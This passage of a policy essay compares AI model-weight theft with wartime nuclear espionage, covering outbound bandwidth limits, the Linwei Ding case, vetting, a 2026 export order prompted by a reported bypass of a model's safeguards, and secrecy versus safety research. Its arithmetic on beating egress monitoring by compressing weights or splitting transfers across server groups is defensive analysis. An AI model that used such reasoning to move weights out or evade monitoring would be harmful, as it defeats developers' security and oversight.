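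Training methods are closer to what the wartime spies stole. They include the model's structure, the order and settings of its training, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Some would fill thousands of pages, like the Manhattan Project's process records, but others fit in a sentence, and a rival who learned that a certain shortcut works could avoid months of failed experiments.

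Much training data comes from the public internet, but developers spend heavily on selecting it and hiring people to write examples. This data resembles nuclear test results, which John Richter considered more valuable than the codes Wen Ho Lee had copied. Both are expensive to produce, and a rival can use them with its own methods.

Tacit skill plays much the same role in AI as in nuclear weapons work. Experienced AI researchers know which ideas deserve a costly experiment and can tell early that a training run is going wrong. Stolen weights do not contain this knowledge. A rival could use the model, study it and train it further, but might still be unable to build the next one.

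### Slowing a theft down

Model weights are easy to copy, but the file is so large that it is hard to move quickly. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) calls copying them trivial for someone with "unthrottled access," so one defense is to limit transfer speed. A two-terabyte file takes about 4.4 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit a second and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

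| What leaves the network | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion parameters at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| The same parameters compressed to half a byte each | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| The files on Wen Ho Lee's tapes | 800 megabytes | 6 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| 2,000 pages of plain text | 4 megabytes | Under a second | 32 seconds |

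A limit on outgoing data therefore gives the defenders time. If monitoring has a 1 percent chance of detecting the theft each day, it will catch about 84 percent of thefts that last 185 days and almost none that last 4.4 hours. Compressing the model helps the thief, though it lowers the model's quality somewhat. If compression shortened the theft to 46 days, the same monitoring would catch only about 37 percent.

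The limit is harder to apply to a model in public use, because the machines that hold the weights also have to send out answers. At 200 characters a second for each user, one megabit a second is enough for about 600 users. A popular service needs many groups of machines, each with its own copy of the weights. A thief who controlled 100 groups could send a different part of the file from each and steal the whole file in under two days, so the company has to monitor the total data sent out as well as each connection. It also has to stop people from carrying the weights out on a disk.

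Such limits do almost nothing to protect methods, because a spy could send out 2,000 pages within seconds and tacit skill doesn't travel over the network.

Some developers have promised defenses of this kind. In July 2023 seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included safeguards to protect unreleased model weights from insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It aimed these measures mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers and did not claim that they would stop a determined government. Outsiders can do little to check such promises, and the companies can revise them.

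### Are trusted insiders the main danger?

Most nuclear secrets that can be traced got out through people with legitimate access. The best precedent for a private company is the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who joined the Dutch engineering contractor FDO in 1972. FDO worked for Urenco, a European consortium that used centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations. In 1974 Khan helped translate German centrifuge documents at the enrichment plant in Almelo, and he copied designs he did not need for his job. A colleague, Frits Veerman, grew suspicious and reported him. Khan left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 and went on to lead its enrichment program.

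Khan also went home knowing which European companies made the parts, and Pakistan bought many of those parts. Even so, Pakistan needed years to enrich uranium for a weapon, and it did not test one until 1998. Khan later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

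The Netherlands had no nuclear weapons, and the contractor treated the centrifuge as a commercial product. AI companies are in a similar position because they hire internationally, compete on speed, and have employees with ordinary commercial reasons to share documents.

The AI case most like Khan's is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* dates his uploads of confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Ding took plans for the infrastructure used to make models, much as Russell McNutt had given the KGB plans of the K-25 plant. None of the published charges concern model weights.

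While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Zhisuan document said of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." Prosecutors said that while he was promoting the company in China, an intern used his badge to make it look like he was in the office. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023.

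A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official quoted in The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on August 20 that Judge Vince Chhabria had thrown out the economic espionage part of the verdict. He found too little evidence that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding had known or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. Ding had applied to a Chinese talent program, but only in late 2023, after that period.

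On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day for the trade-secret thefts, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that one of them, the venture firm MiraclePlus, denies having invested in Zhisuan.

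The outcome resembles the nuclear cases in which prosecutors could prove what a suspect had taken but not whom he meant to help. AI secrets also have less legal protection. The Atomic Energy Act makes Restricted Data secret from the moment it exists, but no American law does the same for information about AI, so Ding's lawyers could argue that the documents were not trade secrets.

Still, the nuclear record may exaggerate the role of insiders. In 1945 a foreign intelligence service needed someone inside Los Alamos, but hackers can now attack a company from abroad. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, have proposed five levels of security for AI models. According to AI Frontiers, the highest is meant to withstand state operations with more than 1,000 people, which might combine hacking with recruited employees and tampered hardware. An insider could be just one part of such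 an attack, perhaps an employee tricked into giving up a password.

AI companies should be able to compartmentalize model weights with less disruption to their work than Groves faced in compartmentalizing bomb designs. Fuchs had to understand the whole bomb to do his job, but the RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI developers does not require direct access to a leading model's full weights. Compartmentalization will protect methods less well than weights, because researchers need to discuss their methods.

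### Does late detection still help?

Investigators usually took five to eleven years to identify the wartime atomic spies. Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, only 22 months after his first upload, but AI developers now replace their leading models every few months. If a company takes two years to discover that someone has copied its weights, the thief has already had whatever lead the model could give.

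Rapid replacement often makes the theft of a model less worrying commercially, because the stolen model soon falls behind newer ones. But a model that can help someone break into computers keeps that ability when a better model appears, although defenders may by then have repaired the weaknesses it could find. Methods also tend to last longer than models, since developers carry much of what they learn from one generation to the next.

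Late detection would still help by stopping an active source. Fuchs spied for about eight years, and catching a similar employee in the second year would protect every later model. But nobody can recall weights once they have left the developer's control. Developers should therefore spend more on stopping a transfer in progress than the nuclear precedent alone would suggest.

### How much is a few months' lead worth?

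An early comparison of nuclear and AI espionage argued in 2021 that even a small gain in time, like the one spying gave the Soviet Union, could be strategically important, citing the Korean War as an example. The example is doubtful, but the point is plausible. If a technology gives a country a military advantage only until a rival acquires it, spying that halves the rival's delay also halves how long the advantage lasts.

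According to the same comparison, spying would probably matter less if developers could keep improving AI mainly by building larger models, because a rival who stole an idea would still have to pay for the computing power. That reasoning holds for training methods, but theft of model weights would matter more, because the more a developer spends on training, the more a thief saves by copying the result.

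Other developments since 2021 have borne out parts of the argument. One was the suggestion that engineering knowledge about chips would become more important if governments restricted trade in them. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Another was the expectation that money would be a stronger motive than it had been at Los Alamos, partly because private-sector thieves risk lighter punishment. Ding, who was trying to start a company, received a sentence of less than a year.

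The strongest reason for doubt is that a stolen bomb design saved the Soviet project no time while the Soviets lacked plutonium. A developer short of chips would be in a similar position with stolen training methods. Stealing a model's weights avoids the need for chips to train it, but a rival that can run only a few copies may gain little from having the best model. How much it gains depends on the use. Finding weaknesses in a particular computer network might take a few dozen chips, while supporting an entire economy would take a great many data centers.

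### Vetting and the export order of June 2026

The nuclear cases offer no simple rule about vetting people by origin. Khan and Ding were foreign nationals who took secrets to use in their home countries, but Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Jonathan Toebbe were American, and Nunn May was British. A company that watched only its Chinese staff would miss people like them, and the dispute over Wen Ho Lee's treatment shows how suspicion based on origin can harm both the investigation and the suspect.

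Excluding researchers from China would do more harm in AI than at a weapons laboratory, because nearly half of top-tier AI researchers came originally from China, by one measure that AI Frontiers cites. It could also strengthen China. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist whom officials suspected of being a communist, and he became a leader of China's missile program.

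A rule based on nationality can affect people it does not target, as a brief US restriction on two AI models showed in 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for all its customers.

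The export-control order was about misuse, not theft. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which let users find software vulnerabilities. It replied that the demonstration revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The order rested partly on a rule against exports that might serve foreign military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular leading model.

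A second letter on June 26 allowed Anthropic's foreign staff and selected partners to use Mythos 5 again, but did not mention an exemption for Fable 5. Four days later the department lifted the limits on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). For two weeks or more, foreign employees who worked on the safeguards could not lawfully use the models to study the weakness that had alarmed the government. The order applied equally to Canadian and Chinese engineers, but did not restrict Americans, including any who meant to steal.

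Vetting individuals is more promising than excluding people by nationality. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, favor risk-based checks, which they think would let American developers keep recruiting the world's best researchers. Ding's case suggests signs that such checks might look for, regardless of where a person was born. He had an undisclosed second job, sent company files to a private account, and appeared to be in the office while he was in China.

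Companies cannot search intelligence files, so they would need the government's help to learn whether a foreign service had approached an applicant. The government has taken some steps toward closer cooperation. A presidential memorandum of June 5, NSPM-11, directs agencies to guard leading models and their data centers from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. It also calls for working with the private sector to improve security, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*.

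Help with background checks would fit that purpose, but DOE's experience with foreign visitors suggests the benefit would be modest. Some of DOE's checks took more than six months, and they could reveal only what the agencies already knew. A company that trains a new model in that time would need much faster checks.

### Does secrecy get in the way of safety?

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, as it did in the W88 investigation. It could similarly slow research on keeping powerful AI models under human control, because researchers can learn faster if they can examine one another's models and results.

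*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history. Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the researchers it covers, argue that secrecy can damage an organization's own deliberation and the trust that rivals need to cooperate. Citing the Soviet spies, Toby Ord argues that even security as strict as that at Los Alamos would let the main ideas out, so rivals would stay close behind. He concludes that a developer should not put off safety research until just before it builds a very powerful model, because its lead would not give it enough time to finish the work.

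Ord's conclusion is sound if leaked ideas are enough to keep rivals close, but it is less certain if rivals also need computing power. In either case, starting safety research early is a worthwhile precaution because it takes few resources.

Openness also has risks, because a paper explaining how a dangerous ability arises may help someone reproduce it. Developers could adopt something like the test that Smyth and Tolman used in 1945, publishing what outside researchers need to judge the risks and withholding what would mainly save a rival work. They can keep the weights secret while outsiders test the model. Anthropic says that government bodies and private organizations helped with thousands of hours of attempts to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its release. This scrutiny is useful, although the company chose the private testers and described the results itself.

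### Where the analogy breaks down

Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, while a nuclear weapon has one narrow use. Hatz adds that private companies are prominent in AI, software is hard to detect, and people disagree about how dangerous AI is. She replies that the comparison can still be instructive, because it is useful to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair reason to study the history, but not to copy the policies.

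Commercial use weakens secrecy most directly. The United States could keep its warheads in guarded bunkers, but a developer earns money by letting strangers use its model. Customers can train their own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation to build its R1 model. Distillation copies much of a model's behavior without copying the weights, so vetting staff and limiting outgoing files would not prevent it.

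Some companies publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. A thief who steals a secret model therefore gains only its advantage over the best free one. This limit did not exist in 1945, when no atomic bombs were freely available.

A thief has more targets when several companies have models of similar quality. If five such companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing their weights in a given year, the chance that at least one loses them is about 41 percent. One careful company cannot prevent thefts from the others. Los Alamos was the only American laboratory designing atomic bombs during the war, but AI researchers can lawfully move from one company to another and take their tacit skill with them.

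Rivals may not need to steal AI secrets. China trains a large share of the world's best AI researchers, who can read the same published papers as their American colleagues and run their own experiments. China's commerce ministry said in October 2026 that the country's progress in AI came from its own research and had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, though that statement is no better as evidence than China's earlier denial about the neutron bomb. When a capable rival is only months from finding a method, stealing it saves only those months. Stealing the weights could save more time if the rival knows how to train such a model but cannot get enough chips.
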